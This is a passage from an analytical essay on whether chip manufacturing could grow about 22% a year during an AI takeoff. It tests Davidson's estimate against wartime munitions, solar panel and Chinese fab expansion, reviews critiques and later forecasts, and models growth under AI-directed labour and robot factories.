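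By 1944 these plants made up a third of all manufacturing capital, and munitions were about 40% of manufacturing output. Some of the new plants made materials rather than weapons, but new plants were probably still a large part of the munitions industry. So the war is evidence that governments can build new factories very quickly, as well as convert existing ones. Davidson may therefore discount the munitions record too heavily for refitting.

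However, American manufacturing capital as a whole grew only about 11% a year over the same period. The government's share could grow so much faster because the rest of a large industrial economy supplied it with steel, machines and builders. Even so, machine tools ran short early, and the government was already rationing them in December 1941, when it had hardly begun to ration anything else.

The chip industry has less help of this kind, because companies that make chip manufacturing equipment sell almost entirely to chipmakers and have little other production to redirect. They would have to expand before fabs could, or at least alongside them. ASML's current plans would increase the number of installed EUV machines by 21–23% a year, well below the 61% growth in wartime government plant.

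The financing would be easier to copy. Most American aircraft contracts reimbursed the manufacturer's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each aircraft, so the government carried most of the risk. Britain and France also took on some of the risk by helping to pay for American aircraft factories before the United States entered the war. AI companies could take on chipmakers' risk in the same way.

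Contracts that covered every cost were not essential, though. Scherner and Streb found that Germany replaced them with fixed prices in 1937. Under both systems, the state was certain to keep buying.

### Simpler designs and learning

Before the war, American manufacturers built most aircraft to order, almost by hand. The military then agreed to buy standard models, and separate centres made any changes a particular service wanted. This let factories use production lines and interchangeable parts. Germany told its aircraft makers in 1938 to concentrate on fewer types.

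Chipmakers have much less to gain from this, because fabs have been mass-producing standard designs for decades. They could still offer fewer products, since each change of product takes some engineering time. Copying existing fabs instead of upgrading them might help more, though chips would then improve more slowly.

Experience also raised wartime output. Ilzetzki studied 61 American aircraft plants. Officials tended to give orders to the best plants, so the study used shifts in military strategy to isolate the effect of demand. When demand for a plant's aircraft rose 1%, its output from the same labour and equipment rose by about a third of a percent.

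The gains over the following year were 60–100% larger in plants that had been running closer to full capacity, which had more reason to find improvements. These plants also moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand. This would be harder for a fab because a wafer has to go through hundreds of steps in the same controlled building, though packaging and testing are easier to outsource.

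*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that productivity across American manufacturing fell 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944, even though factories became more productive at making individual aircraft. A factory that got better at making one model of bomber lost much of that advantage when it switched to another. Shortages also left factories waiting for parts, and firms hoarded materials in case they ran out.

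A crash expansion of chipmaking could avoid some of these losses if companies kept making the same products, but it probably wouldn't avoid the shortages. A fab with 95% of its machines may produce nothing if the missing 5% includes the machines for a step that every wafer needs. If many fabs competed for the same equipment, companies might hoard spare machines, as wartime manufacturers hoarded metal.

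### Solar panels

Solar manufacturing has grown quickly for much longer than any wartime industry did. The world installed about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2010 and 600 gigawatts in 2024, which is an instantaneous growth rate of about 25% a year. About three percentage points of that came from panels producing more power for their size, so the area of panels installed grew about 22% a year. The match with Davidson's estimate is a coincidence, but solar's growth shows that a manufacturing industry can sustain such a rate for more than a decade.

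The solar panel industry grew by an average of about 17% a year from 2011 to 2019 and 33% a year from 2019 to 2024. Demand explains much of the difference, since governments changed their subsidies and panels became cheap enough to sell without them. By 2024 factories could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, far more than customers were buying. Prices collapsed, and the largest manufacturers lost money and stopped expanding. So the physical limit on growth was probably higher than 25% a year, at least in later years.

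The solar industry also overcame a shortage of the highly purified silicon that panels need. The shortage pushed the spot price from around $30 a kilogram in the early 2000s to more than $400 in 2008. Manufacturers used less silicon in each panel, new producers built purification plants, and the price fell back within a few years. Annual installations roughly quadrupled between 2005 and 2008 despite the shortage.

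Solar's growth is only partly encouraging for chip supply. Purifying silicon was an established chemical process that new companies could learn. Only ASML has managed to make a commercial EUV machine, although China has been trying for years. Making a solar cell also takes far fewer steps than making a processor, and it doesn't require patterns a few nanometres wide. A solar factory can be running in about a year, so solar manufacturers can respond to demand much sooner than chipmakers can.

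### China's chip fabs

China's expansion of chip production is the closest case because the product is the same. In 2014 the government set up a national chip investment fund, which has raised nearly 700 billion yuan (almost $100 billion) in three rounds. Local governments have added land, loans and subsidies.

SEMI expected Chinese capacity to grow 15% in 2024 and 14% in 2025, from about 7.7 million wafers a month in 2023 to 10.1 million (in 200 mm equivalents), a little under a third of the world total. Capacity in the rest of the world would grow only about 4% in 2025, so China would account for more than half of that year's new capacity. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, grew at a similar pace over a longer period, from about 520,000 wafers a month at the end of 2020 to 950,000 at the end of 2024, or about 16% a year.

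Spending grew faster than capacity, as it has elsewhere. China's purchases of chipmaking equipment rose from about $13 billion in 2019 to $50 billion in 2024, an instantaneous rate of 26% a year. Some companies were stockpiling machines before the United States and its allies tightened their export controls.

China's growth rate could understate how fast the whole chip industry could grow, because export controls block China's access to EUV machines and some other advanced tools. Most of its new fabs also make older kinds of chips, for which demand is limited and prices are under pressure.

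But China also had advantages that the world as a whole would lack. It bought roughly 40% of all chipmaking equipment in 2024, and its companies hired experienced engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. If every country expanded at once, they could not all buy such a large share of the equipment or hire each other's engineers. Older processes are also easier to copy than leading-edge ones. The whole industry therefore probably could not expand its leading-edge capacity much faster than 15% a year unless its equipment suppliers expanded first.

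### How far these rates carry over to chips

The table sets the cases side by side, with growth again given as an instantaneous rate.

| Case | Starting size | Average growth | Duration | What slowed or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American munitions | $1.5 billion a year in 1940, at 1944 prices | 83% | 4 years | The military had enough weapons |
| British munitions | $3.5 billion a year in 1940, at 1944 prices | 29% | 4 years | Shortage of workers |
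| Solar panels | 17 gigawatts a year in 2010 | 25% | 14 years | Too many panels for the market |
| Chinese fabs | 7.7 million wafers a month in 2023 | 14% | 2 years (forecast) | Export controls and weak demand for older chips |

The fastest-growing industries were small compared with the economies supplying them. The United States had spent barely 5% of its 1940–45 defence total by the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to Field. It could multiply munitions output because it already had most of the necessary factories, materials and skills.

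Chipmaking is small compared with the world economy but large compared with its specialised suppliers. The supply of money and ordinary construction workers could support growth at something like American wartime rates, but the supply of EUV machines and experienced engineers probably could not. None of the historical cases included an essential machine that only one company could make, so we can't infer from them how quickly such a company could expand if customers paid any price.

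They do give some reason to doubt confident estimates of the limit. In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. The prominent economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to make them. According to Ilzetzki, American factories made about twice that many in 1944 alone.

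## What growth rate follows if people still do the building

Davidson used evidence of this kind to estimate that chip production would grow 22% a year if the world were building chips as fast as it could. He assumes that people do the building, and he models AI's contribution separately.

He called the numbers in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He gave two significant figures only to show where his uncertainty was centred, and thought one would be more appropriate, so "about 20%" would express his view equally well.

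### How Davidson got to 22%

For each record, Davidson looked at the growth rates and chose the range he thought they supported for chip production. The last column gives the middle of each range.

| Evidence | Rates he found | Range he chose | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 15–30% | 22.5% |
| Wartime munitions | 20–45%, with the US up to 80% | 20–30% | 25% |
| Fab build times | 14–35% | 10–25% | 17.5% |

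The average of the three midpoints is 21.7%, which he rounded to 22%.

His judgment noticeably affected this result. Without the American munitions figure, the midpoints of the rates he found average 26%. He raised the TSMC range slightly because demand would be stronger after wake-up. He lowered the other two because he thought chip production would be harder to expand than those records suggested.

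He set his lower bound at 10% partly because anything less felt very low for a world trying its best to make more chips. Growth above 40%, his upper bound, seemed too fast to him for a complicated process that needs so many specialists. The average of his three ranges is much narrower, from 15% to 28%.

### Whether it makes sense to average the three

Davidson's three estimates measure different quantities, whereas averaging works best when estimates measure the same quantity and have different errors. TSMC's record is in dollars, the munitions record is in weapons valued at fixed prices, and the build times concern the number of fabs. He then applies the average to the number of chips, which none of the three measures.

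The mismatch matters most for TSMC, whose wafer shipments grew about 15% in 2025, only about half as fast as its revenue. Replacing the TSMC midpoint with 15% lowers the overall average to 19%. One year of data is a weak basis for a correction, but a correction of this size would hardly change Davidson's conclusion.

The average also changes little if one input is left out. It is 20% without munitions, 21% without TSMC and 24% without build times. This isn't strong evidence that the answer is right, because Davidson chose all three ranges himself. If he misjudged what was plausible for chips, the mistake would have shifted every range in the same direction.

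The inputs could share other errors too. TSMC's growth depends partly on how long its fabs take to build, so those two records aren't independent. None of the three inputs shows what happens when every chipmaker wants more EUV machines at once.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If each of three estimates has a typical error of *σ* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

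*σ × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)*

If *σ* is 10 percentage points, the average has a typical error of 5.8 points when the errors are independent, 8.2 points when their correlation is 0.5, and 10 points when their correlation is 1. Davidson was therefore right to give wide bounds.

Averaging also has a more basic problem if any of the inputs is a limit. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report raised this about a different estimate. Davidson had averaged several figures for how much more computing power takeoff would require, and the reviewer thought some of them were lower bounds. If one argument shows that a number is at least 2 and another shows that it is at least 5, the number is at least 5, and averaging them to 3.5 makes no sense.

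Chip output can grow only as fast as the lowest limit on its growth allows. If builders could expand the number of fab buildings by 35% a year, suppliers could expand the stock of machines by 22%, and chipmakers could expand their trained staff by 15%, output could grow only about 15% a year unless fabs found a way to run with fewer people. The average of the three rates, 24%, would be too high. Averaging the estimates based on TSMC's revenue and wartime munitions is reasonable because both are analogies. Build times are closer to a limit, and a better estimate would consider separate limits for machines and staff.

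### What 10%, 22% and 40% would lead to

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in output. The last column starts from SEMI's forecast of 1.16 million wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2026.

| Instantaneous rate | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years | Advanced wafers per month after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 million |
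| 22% | 3.0 times | 9.0 times | 10.5 million |
| 40% | 7.4 times | 55 times | 63 million |

If the world's capacity for making advanced chips grew 40% a year, in ten years it would be about four times today's capacity for chips of every kind. At 10% a year, it would still be smaller after ten years than the capacity memory makers have today.

Because growth compounds, uncertainty about the rate raises average output. If annual growth rates of 10%, 22% and 40% were equally likely, average output after ten years would be about 13 times its starting level, compared with about 7 times at a steady 22%. It would take a steady rate of about 29% to match that average. A forecast of the average number of chips therefore needs a higher rate than Davidson's central guess, although output is still more likely than not to fall below that average.

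### The estimate's place in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson uses the 22% in the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation that Epoch AI programmed. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a version in which users can adjust the parameters and see how the results change.

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run (its computing work, adjusted for better algorithms). This determines how many tasks AI can automate. The simulation then updates the economy, the chips and the software, and repeats the calculation. Investment grows at roughly its historical rate until AI reaches the 6% threshold for wake-up, then switches to the faster rates all at once.

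The 22% could rise, because faster economic growth adds to spending on compute. In Davidson's example, GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, which adds four points to the growth of spending on the largest training run. But having more money to spend on chips doesn't necessarily make fabs faster to build, so the extra growth is plausible only if whatever is speeding up the economy also speeds up chipmakers and their suppliers.

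Davidson caps spending on compute at 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year when he was writing. He reasoned that workers receive about 60% of output as wages, so a world that used AI in place of human brains might spend a similar share on chips. He cut this to 10% to allow for the other costs of running AI and the possibility that AI would earn less than people do now. In his simulations, AI can usually do all cognitive work before spending reaches the cap.

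Davidson's $10 trillion limit on compute spending is closer than it was when he chose it. If all chip sales count as spending on compute, growth of 22% a year from the $550 billion he cited would take 13 years to reach the limit. Starting from the $1.8 trillion that WSTS forecasts for 2026, it would take less than eight years. But much of the increase in sales since then came from higher prices. Davidson uses dollars to measure the number of chips when he estimates growth, while the limit depends on actual dollars, so if chips cost twice as much, the world would reach the limit with half as many.

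### How much of the growth comes from fabs

Davidson often measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Dividing an instantaneous growth rate by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, converts it to orders of magnitude a year. The table shows the result for the growth that Davidson expects from human investment alone at the start of wake-up.

| Source of growth in the largest training run | Instantaneous rate | Orders of magnitude a year |
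|---|---|---|
| More chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| A larger share of the world's chips in one training run | 72% | 0.31 |
| Better chips | 23% | 0.10 |
| Better software | 31% | 0.13 |

These add up to 0.64 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.33 once the share of chips can't rise any further. Davidson's totals are slightly higher, at about 0.7 and 0.4. Some of the difference in the later period could be because he expects chips to improve faster as research spending accumulates. If cumulative spending eventually grew 17% a year, better chips would add 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, nearly four times as much as building fabs.

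The second row is less certain than it looks because Davidson's summary equates a 72% rate with tripling every year, when 72% is only about a doubling. Tripling would require a rate of 110%, which would make new fabs an even smaller part of the early growth.

The largest training run can grow this quickly at first because its developer can buy or rent chips that already exist. Davidson thought no training run was likely to use more than about 10% of the world's computing power. In 2022 that left room for a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase, but he expected this to shrink to between tenfold and a hundredfold by 2030. One company could use much of that room by agreeing to buy most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year. After that, it would depend on new fabs for more chips.

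### The contrast with Bio Anchors

Davidson's model extends Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, which forecasts when AI will become transformative by comparing AI training with biological processes such as brain development. In her forecast, spending on the largest training run grows 28% a year until it reaches about $200 billion, or 1% of the American economy. After that, it grows 3% a year, roughly in line with the economy.

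Davidson expects spending on the largest training run to keep growing at 22% a year, because the supply of chips keeps growing and AI is valuable enough for people to buy them. He caps this spending at about 1% of world output, or $1 trillion. Growing from $200 billion to the cap would take about seven years at 22% a year and more than fifty at 3%.

Davidson attributes about two years of the difference between his timeline and Cotra's to faster growth in training spending. Some of that growth comes from concentrating chips in a single training run early on, so building more fabs must account for only part of the two years. He attributes another six years to AI systems that speed up research and the economy before they can do everything.

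### How much the estimate matters to takeoff

Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude. In a simple version of his model without AI labour, using a larger share of the world's chips provides one order of magnitude. The other three take about eight years, at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

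The table shows how the result changes with different rates of growth in chip output, keeping everything else the same.

| Growth in chip output | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to gain three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 8.6 |
| 22% | 0.40 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 6.3 |

Across Davidson's whole range, the difference is little more than two years. The effect is even smaller when AI helps with research, because software and chips then improve much faster. The median simulated takeoff requires an increase of 3.3 orders of magnitude in about three years. Growth of 22% in chip output would provide less than a tenth of that.

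Chip production matters more in a slow takeoff. One in ten of Davidson's simulated takeoffs lasts at least 12.5 years. In that time, yearly output would rise 3.5-fold at 10%, 16-fold at 22% and almost 150-fold at 40%, unless spending reached its limit first. Another one in ten lasts no more than 0.8 years. Output would then rise only about 40% even at the highest of these rates, and most of the extra chips would come from fabs that companies had started building before takeoff.

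The published sensitivity results are consistent with this, since Davidson does not list growth in chip production among the seven parameters that matter most for takeoff speed. The most important are how much compute it would take to train AI that can do every task, and how much less it would take to train AI that can do 20% of tasks. Several others concern how quickly research turns into progress.

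Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code for the simulation, tests each parameter at a low, a central and a high value while keeping the others at their central values. Epoch AI calls this analysis superficial. The reviewer of Davidson's report pointed out that this method can mislead if a parameter matters more when the others take different values. For example, chip production would matter more if software research had nearly stopped producing gains, because developers would have fewer other ways to make progress.

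The reviewer suggested averaging each parameter's effect over many possible values of the others. Davidson's main simulations do vary all the parameters together, but in them, when one kind of AI investment grows quickly, the others tend to as well. So if a simulation with rapid chip growth has a fast takeoff, the cause may be research spending more than the additional chips.

The ranking also depends on what developers do with their chips. An AI system can often perform better if it spends longer on each problem, so a developer with plenty of chips might automate a task without training a stronger system. Davidson left this out of his central simulations, and the reviewer thought he should include it. He estimated that including it would bring full automation forward by about five years. It would also make the total number of chips more important, since every AI system working on a problem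 needs some of them.

### Criticisms of the estimate, and replies

Kannegieter (2023), *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is the most detailed public review of Davidson's report. It gives five reasons to expect slower progress than Davidson does, two of which affect chip supply.

Kannegieter argues that AI will raise economic output less than Davidson assumes, because companies may replace workers with AI that is cheaper but not as good, and some of the people who lose their jobs won't find equally productive work. In the model, spending on compute rises with GDP, so it would also grow more slowly. If AI increased world output by 50% over five years instead of doubling it, spending would grow about six percentage points a year more slowly.

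In the discussion that followed, Kannegieter agreed with Davidson that total investment could still rise if people invested a larger share of GDP. That reply seems strong for the first several years, because the chip industry's sales are still a small share of world output and could grow 22% a year in an economy growing only 3%. Weak economic growth would matter more as spending approached the 10% limit. The objection about weak growth also concerns how much the world could afford, while the 22% is a guess about how fast the world could build.

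Kannegieter also argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy TSMC's fabs or its expertise. He estimates that this would set AI back by 20 months, the time other companies would need to match TSMC's technology. When he was writing, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale invasion by 2030 at 30%. One commenter replied that the United States was building comparable fabs, so the danger would be greatest over the next five years.

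Twenty months could greatly understate the damage to chip supply, because it measures how far other companies are behind in technology, while replacing the lost output would require many new fabs. Kannegieter cites an estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge chips. If the world lost all of that output and rebuilt at 22% a year, recovery would take more than ten years. TSMC's newer fabs abroad would reduce the loss, and the remaining companies might grow faster from a small base. But Davidson's estimate includes no chance of output falling, so his central growth rate is too high as an average over possible futures, including some where the industry loses its largest producer.

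The same commenter expected new technologies to run into shortages of things that had never been scarce before, and this applies to fabs too. Memory and packaging have each already been the main constraint on AI chips at different times, and an industry growing faster than ever would probably face other constraints. Davidson's method can reflect such shortages only as far as they occurred in the records he used.

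The reviewer of Davidson's report had a broader concern about models of this kind, comparing them to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer suggested starting the simulation in 2012 and checking its predictions for the next ten years. That could test much of the model, but not the 22% figure, because chipmakers have never expanded under the conditions it describes.

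### Later forecasts

Forecasts made since 2023 generally expect computing power to grow much faster than Davidson expected. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* updates his model with Epoch AI's data on recent trends and new assumptions about how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could automate. These changes move the forecast date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030.

In the updated data, developers' spending on training compute grows about 2.5-fold each year, an instantaneous rate of 92%. Davidson forecast that spending on the largest training run would grow at about 97% after wake-up. Spending on training was already growing almost that fast years before wake-up in the model. If the number of chips had grown at 22%, the other 70 points would have had to come from higher chip prices and from training using a larger share of the chips.

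The update assumes that growth in compute slows from 2025, because otherwise each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres by around 2030. Money is therefore the limit in the update, whereas Davidson expected the limit to be chip production. Both limits could apply in turn, with companies short of money until AI is clearly valuable enough to justify the expense, and short of chips after that.

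Developers may also be able to enlarge their training runs without buying more chips. The update's author noted in a comment that GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. A company that spent half of such a budget on one run could use almost nine times as much compute as GPT-4.5's training did.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is a more direct comparison because it predicted the world's stock of AI chips, which it said would reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. The actual stock was equivalent to about 15 million H100s by early 2026, and two-thirds of that was added in 2025. At Davidson's growth rates of 22% for the number of chips and 25% for their quality, each year's new chips would have 60% more computing power in total than the previous year's. If owners retired no chips, the stock would reach the equivalent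 of 57 million H100s by the end of 2027 and 98 million by the end of 2028.

So AI 2027's prediction is only about a year ahead of what Davidson's rates would produce from the same starting point. It also doesn't require fabs to grow faster than 22%, since AI companies can take a larger share of the wafers. If growth continued at Davidson's rates, the stock would reach about 270 million by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's earlier central estimate for training alone, 100 million, is a little over a third of that.

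Newer models also treat investment differently. In GATE, a model by Epoch AI, investment in computing power leads to automation, which raises output and provides money for further investment. Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE, thought it showed better than earlier models how income from AI could pay for more fabs. Davidson, by contrast, doesn't model the incentives to invest and assumes faster growth after wake-up. But a model that explains where the money comes from still needs an estimate of how quickly that money can be turned into working fabs.

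### Whether the boom since 2023 refutes the estimate

Davidson's 22% applies after wake-up, and it is unclear whether wake-up has happened. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued soon after Davidson's report appeared that the model's wake-up date of about 2034 already looked far too late. It also argued that the single date was a modelling convenience and that the real change would be gradual. Chipmakers' behaviour in 2026 fits a gradual change, since they are investing far more than before but still planning for a possible glut.

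If chip output grows slowly before wake-up, the estimate could still be right, because companies might be holding back. But if output grows much faster than 40% before then, the estimate is probably too low, since growth should be easier once everyone is trying harder.

Spending on chips has grown faster than 40%. World chip sales are on course to rise at an instantaneous rate of 82% in 2026. But Davidson's estimate excludes price increases, and shipments of silicon wafers rose only about 13% by area over the year to the third quarter. The number of AI chips has also grown faster than 40%, but these chips used only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers, so fab output didn't have to grow as fast.

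Epoch AI's estimate for leading-edge wafers is stronger evidence against Davidson's view. It estimates that production at 3 to 5 nanometres rose 53% in 2025, an instantaneous rate of 43%, just above the level that would surprise him. Even if higher prices explain part of the increase, it suggests that advanced output can rise quickly until companies run out of new lines to fill and older ones to convert. One year of such growth doesn't show that the industry could sustain it.

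A constant 22% would miss such a pattern. Davidson recognised a similar problem in his forecast of chip research, where he thought spending might more than double in a single jump and then grow more slowly. In production, the equivalent jump would come from chipmakers using all their spare capacity at wake-up, while new fabs are still under construction.

If this raised output by 30% and new fabs then added 15% a year, output would stay ahead of steady 22% growth for 3.7 years, which is longer than the median takeoff. But after ten years, output would be only 5.8 times its starting level, compared with nine times at a steady 22%. The early gain would be smaller for AI chips if the spare capacity was mostly in older fabs, or if the boom had used it up before wake-up.

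## What growth rate follows if AI and robots do the building

Davidson's 22% is based on people mining the materials, building the fabs and running them. If machines did all the work, the workforce could grow as fast as factories could make robots, and chip output might grow much faster. The few published estimates suggest that fully automated industry could start out doubling about once a year, an instantaneous growth rate of 69%. These estimates are rough, and full automation of physical work would probably come too late to affect a three-year takeoff much.

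### The chip production feedback loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. AI could write better AI software, design better chips or, with the help of robots, build more chips. The paper calls the third the chip production feedback loop. In this loop, robots build fabs, the fabs make chips, and developers use the chips to train better AI. That AI designs better robots, which build more fabs.

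The loop closes fully only if machines do every job from mining to the finished chip. They would have to extract and transport the raw materials, build and run the fabs, and make the fabs' equipment, including the EUV machines. Where people are still essential, output can grow faster than the number of workers only if each worker gets more done.

AI would probably automate chip production last, after software and chip research. Writing software is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research is also mostly cognitive, but its specialists work at other companies and often pass on their skills from master to apprentice, which leaves little data to train on. Chip production adds a wide range of physical tasks, and robotics has progressed slowly. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out in *The Industrial Explosion* that a company can run millions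 of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, but producing millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

The delays within each loop differ in the same way. Training a leading AI model takes about three months, making a large stock of newly designed chips takes many months, and building a fab takes years. Davidson defines takeoff as ending when AI could do all cognitive work, which may be well before robots can do all physical work. So people would probably still build most of the fabs that open during takeoff, though with much better advice from AI.

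Early software progress could affect how quickly the loop starts. Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the first, AI improves its own software by six or more orders of magnitude, partly within months, and the resulting technology shortens fab construction before robots take it over. In the second, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows until better chips and more fabs are available. In the third, neither software nor chip design can sustain accelerating progress without more fabs, and AI progress starts at about its 2020–24 pace. The speed of fab construction matters most in the two slower scenarios.

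### When growth would speed up

A feedback loop can produce steady growth, or even slowing growth. Davidson and colleagues' condition for acceleration is that doubling the inputs must more than double the output. Suppose robots and factories spend all their time making more robots and factories, and twice as many of them produce *m* times as much each year. Then

*next doubling time = last doubling time × 2 / m*

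If *m* is exactly 2, growth continues at a constant rate. If *m* is 2.2, each doubling takes 9% less time than the one before. If *m* is 1.8, each doubling takes 11% more time.

They argue that *m* would be above 2 because twice as many robots, with twice as many tools and buildings, can build twice as many new ones. If the robots also improve robot technology at all, output more than doubles. Scarce materials could push *m* down, because miners would have to work poorer deposits, but innovation has historically more than made up for that.

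They put the chance that this loop could sustain accelerating growth by itself at roughly 80%, compared with 65% for chip technology alone, 50% for software alone, and 90% for all three loops together. They describe these judgements as very rough, and the estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The 80% is the chance that growth would eventually speed up, so growth could still be slow for many years.

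The argument is much weaker if a few jobs still need people. Suppose the number of human experts is fixed and output depends on the number of robots as

*output ∝ robots^0.8*

Doubling the robots then raises output only 1.74-fold, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If each doubling also makes robots 26% more productive, *m* rises to 2.19 and growth accelerates. So better technology can make up for a modest shortage of experts if extra robots can partly replace them. If every fab needs a fixed number of experts, extra robots don't help, and the number of fabs can grow only as fast as the number of experts.

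### AI-directed workers

In a rough note published to get feedback, Davidson and Hadshar divide industrial expansion into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and advise them in real time. This stage has no doubling time because it gives a one-time gain. The estimated gain is a factor of 2 from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, 3 from running firms better, and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. These multiply to 12, rounded to about 10.

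A tenfold gain would equal more than ten years of growth at 22%, but fabs would probably gain much less, because leading-edge chipmakers are already among the best-run manufacturers and machines already do most of the processing. Construction has more room to improve. Designing, permitting and building a fab takes about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, so American builders could halve the time by matching Taiwanese practice.

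AI advice might also ease the shortage of experienced staff. In the earlier example, a fab could spare 500 experienced workers, enough to open one new fab. If AI guidance let a new fab open with 250, each existing fab could staff two new ones. With a three-year build time, that would raise growth from 23% to 37% a year, if equipment suppliers could keep up. This seems to be the most plausible way for AI to speed up fab construction during takeoff, because it doesn't require robots.

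### Robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots can do all physical work, their number could at first double in about a year. The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar reach their estimate in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, apparently by mistake.) At that rate, spending all the added value on new factories and machines would double their capital in about two years. According to the note, superhuman management could make this two to four times as fast, cutting the doubling time to a year or less.

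The two-year figure is slightly too long as a doubling time, because new factories would start producing before the two years were up. With continuous reinvestment, it would be

*ln 2 / (2.6 / 5.4) ≈ 1.4 years*

But this assumes that nobody consumes any of the output and no machine wears out. If half the output went to consumers and replacement machines, doubling would take 2.9 years, close to the 3.2 years that Davidson's 22% implies for chips. So most of the speed-up depends on how much better AI would run the factories and how much of their output people would be willing to reinvest.

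The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The calculation assumes that a robot could do six times as much work, because it would work around the clock and at the level of the best workers, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They lengthen this to one or two years because robots multiplying so quickly would need new factories, which would have to recover their costs within months instead of about ten years, and because rushing construction would cost more. They then shorten the estimate to about a year to account for cheap AI labour. They trust this method less than the other, and elsewhere in the note they describe the initial doubling time as "a few years".

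Applying the first method to a fab gives a similar answer. Equipment for advanced processes costs roughly $385,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. That capacity produces twelve wafers a year, which would bring in $210,000 at $17,500 each, so sales would match the cost of the equipment in 1.8 years. But a fab can't make its own lithography machines, and the method works only if factories can switch to making whatever equipment is scarcest. That assumption may be reasonable for manufacturing as a whole, but it is a poor one for chipmaking, which gets all its EUV machines from one company.

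Chip production can grow rapidly even if fabs take a long time to build, but many more fabs must be under construction at once. If fabs take two years to build and their number doubles every year, there must always be three under construction for each one in operation. With about 340 existing fabs and lines for 300 mm wafers, that would be more than 1,000 projects. SEMI expected companies to start 20 in 2026.

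### Nanotechnology

In the final stage, very small machines build things by placing matter precisely. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think the same pattern would hold for machines, and therefore suggest that machines able to rebuild a whole economy might eventually double in days or weeks.

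They also check this by extrapolating from today's robots. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, while 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10^14 of them, a billion times as many. The doubling time would fall from one year to a few days if every hundred-thousandfold increase in numbers cut it to a tenth, but to less than a second if every tenfold increase did. The second result is impossible, so extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude provides only weak evidence.

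Machines of this kind would probably replace fabs instead of building more of them. Davidson and colleagues also note that a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so how fast flies reproduce doesn't show how fast anything could make general-purpose chips. If chip output doubled every six weeks, it would rise 100,000-fold in under two years. The evidence on fabs doesn't support such a rate, but it doesn't rule one out for completely different technology.

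### How long it would take to produce 100 times as much

The effect of acceleration depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Davidson and Hadshar assume that if robots become half as expensive to make, their number can grow twice as fast. They found that halving costs took one to ten doublings of production in chemicals, two to ten in energy, and three in the economy as a whole. They settled on one to five for robots.

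Suppose the same applies to fabs, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings of output. Each doubling then takes 21% less time than the one before. If growth starts at 22% a year, successive doublings take 3.2, 2.5, 2.0, 1.6, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 years. Output reaches 100 times its starting level during the seventh doubling, after 12 years. At a constant 22%, it would take 21 years.

| Reduction in time at each doubling | Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years to 100 times the output, starting at 22% | Years to 100 times the output, starting at 69% |
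|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.9 | 6.6 |
| 13% | 5 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| 21% | 3 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Acceleration makes little difference at first. In every case that starts at 22% growth a year, the first doubling takes 3.2 years, which is longer than the median takeoff. Even if each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before, output takes 8.1 years to rise tenfold, compared with 10.5 years at a constant rate. Starting at 69% makes a much larger difference than any of the reductions in doubling time except the most extreme. With that reduction and a 22% start, the seventh doubling takes less than three weeks.

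Experience may also reduce costs less for fabs than for the industries in the comparison. Computing has become far cheaper mostly because chips have improved, while each wafer of advanced capacity has become more expensive to add. Experience might make construction cheaper if chipmakers kept copying existing fabs, but a fab that costs half as much doesn't necessarily take half as long to build.

### The slowest input

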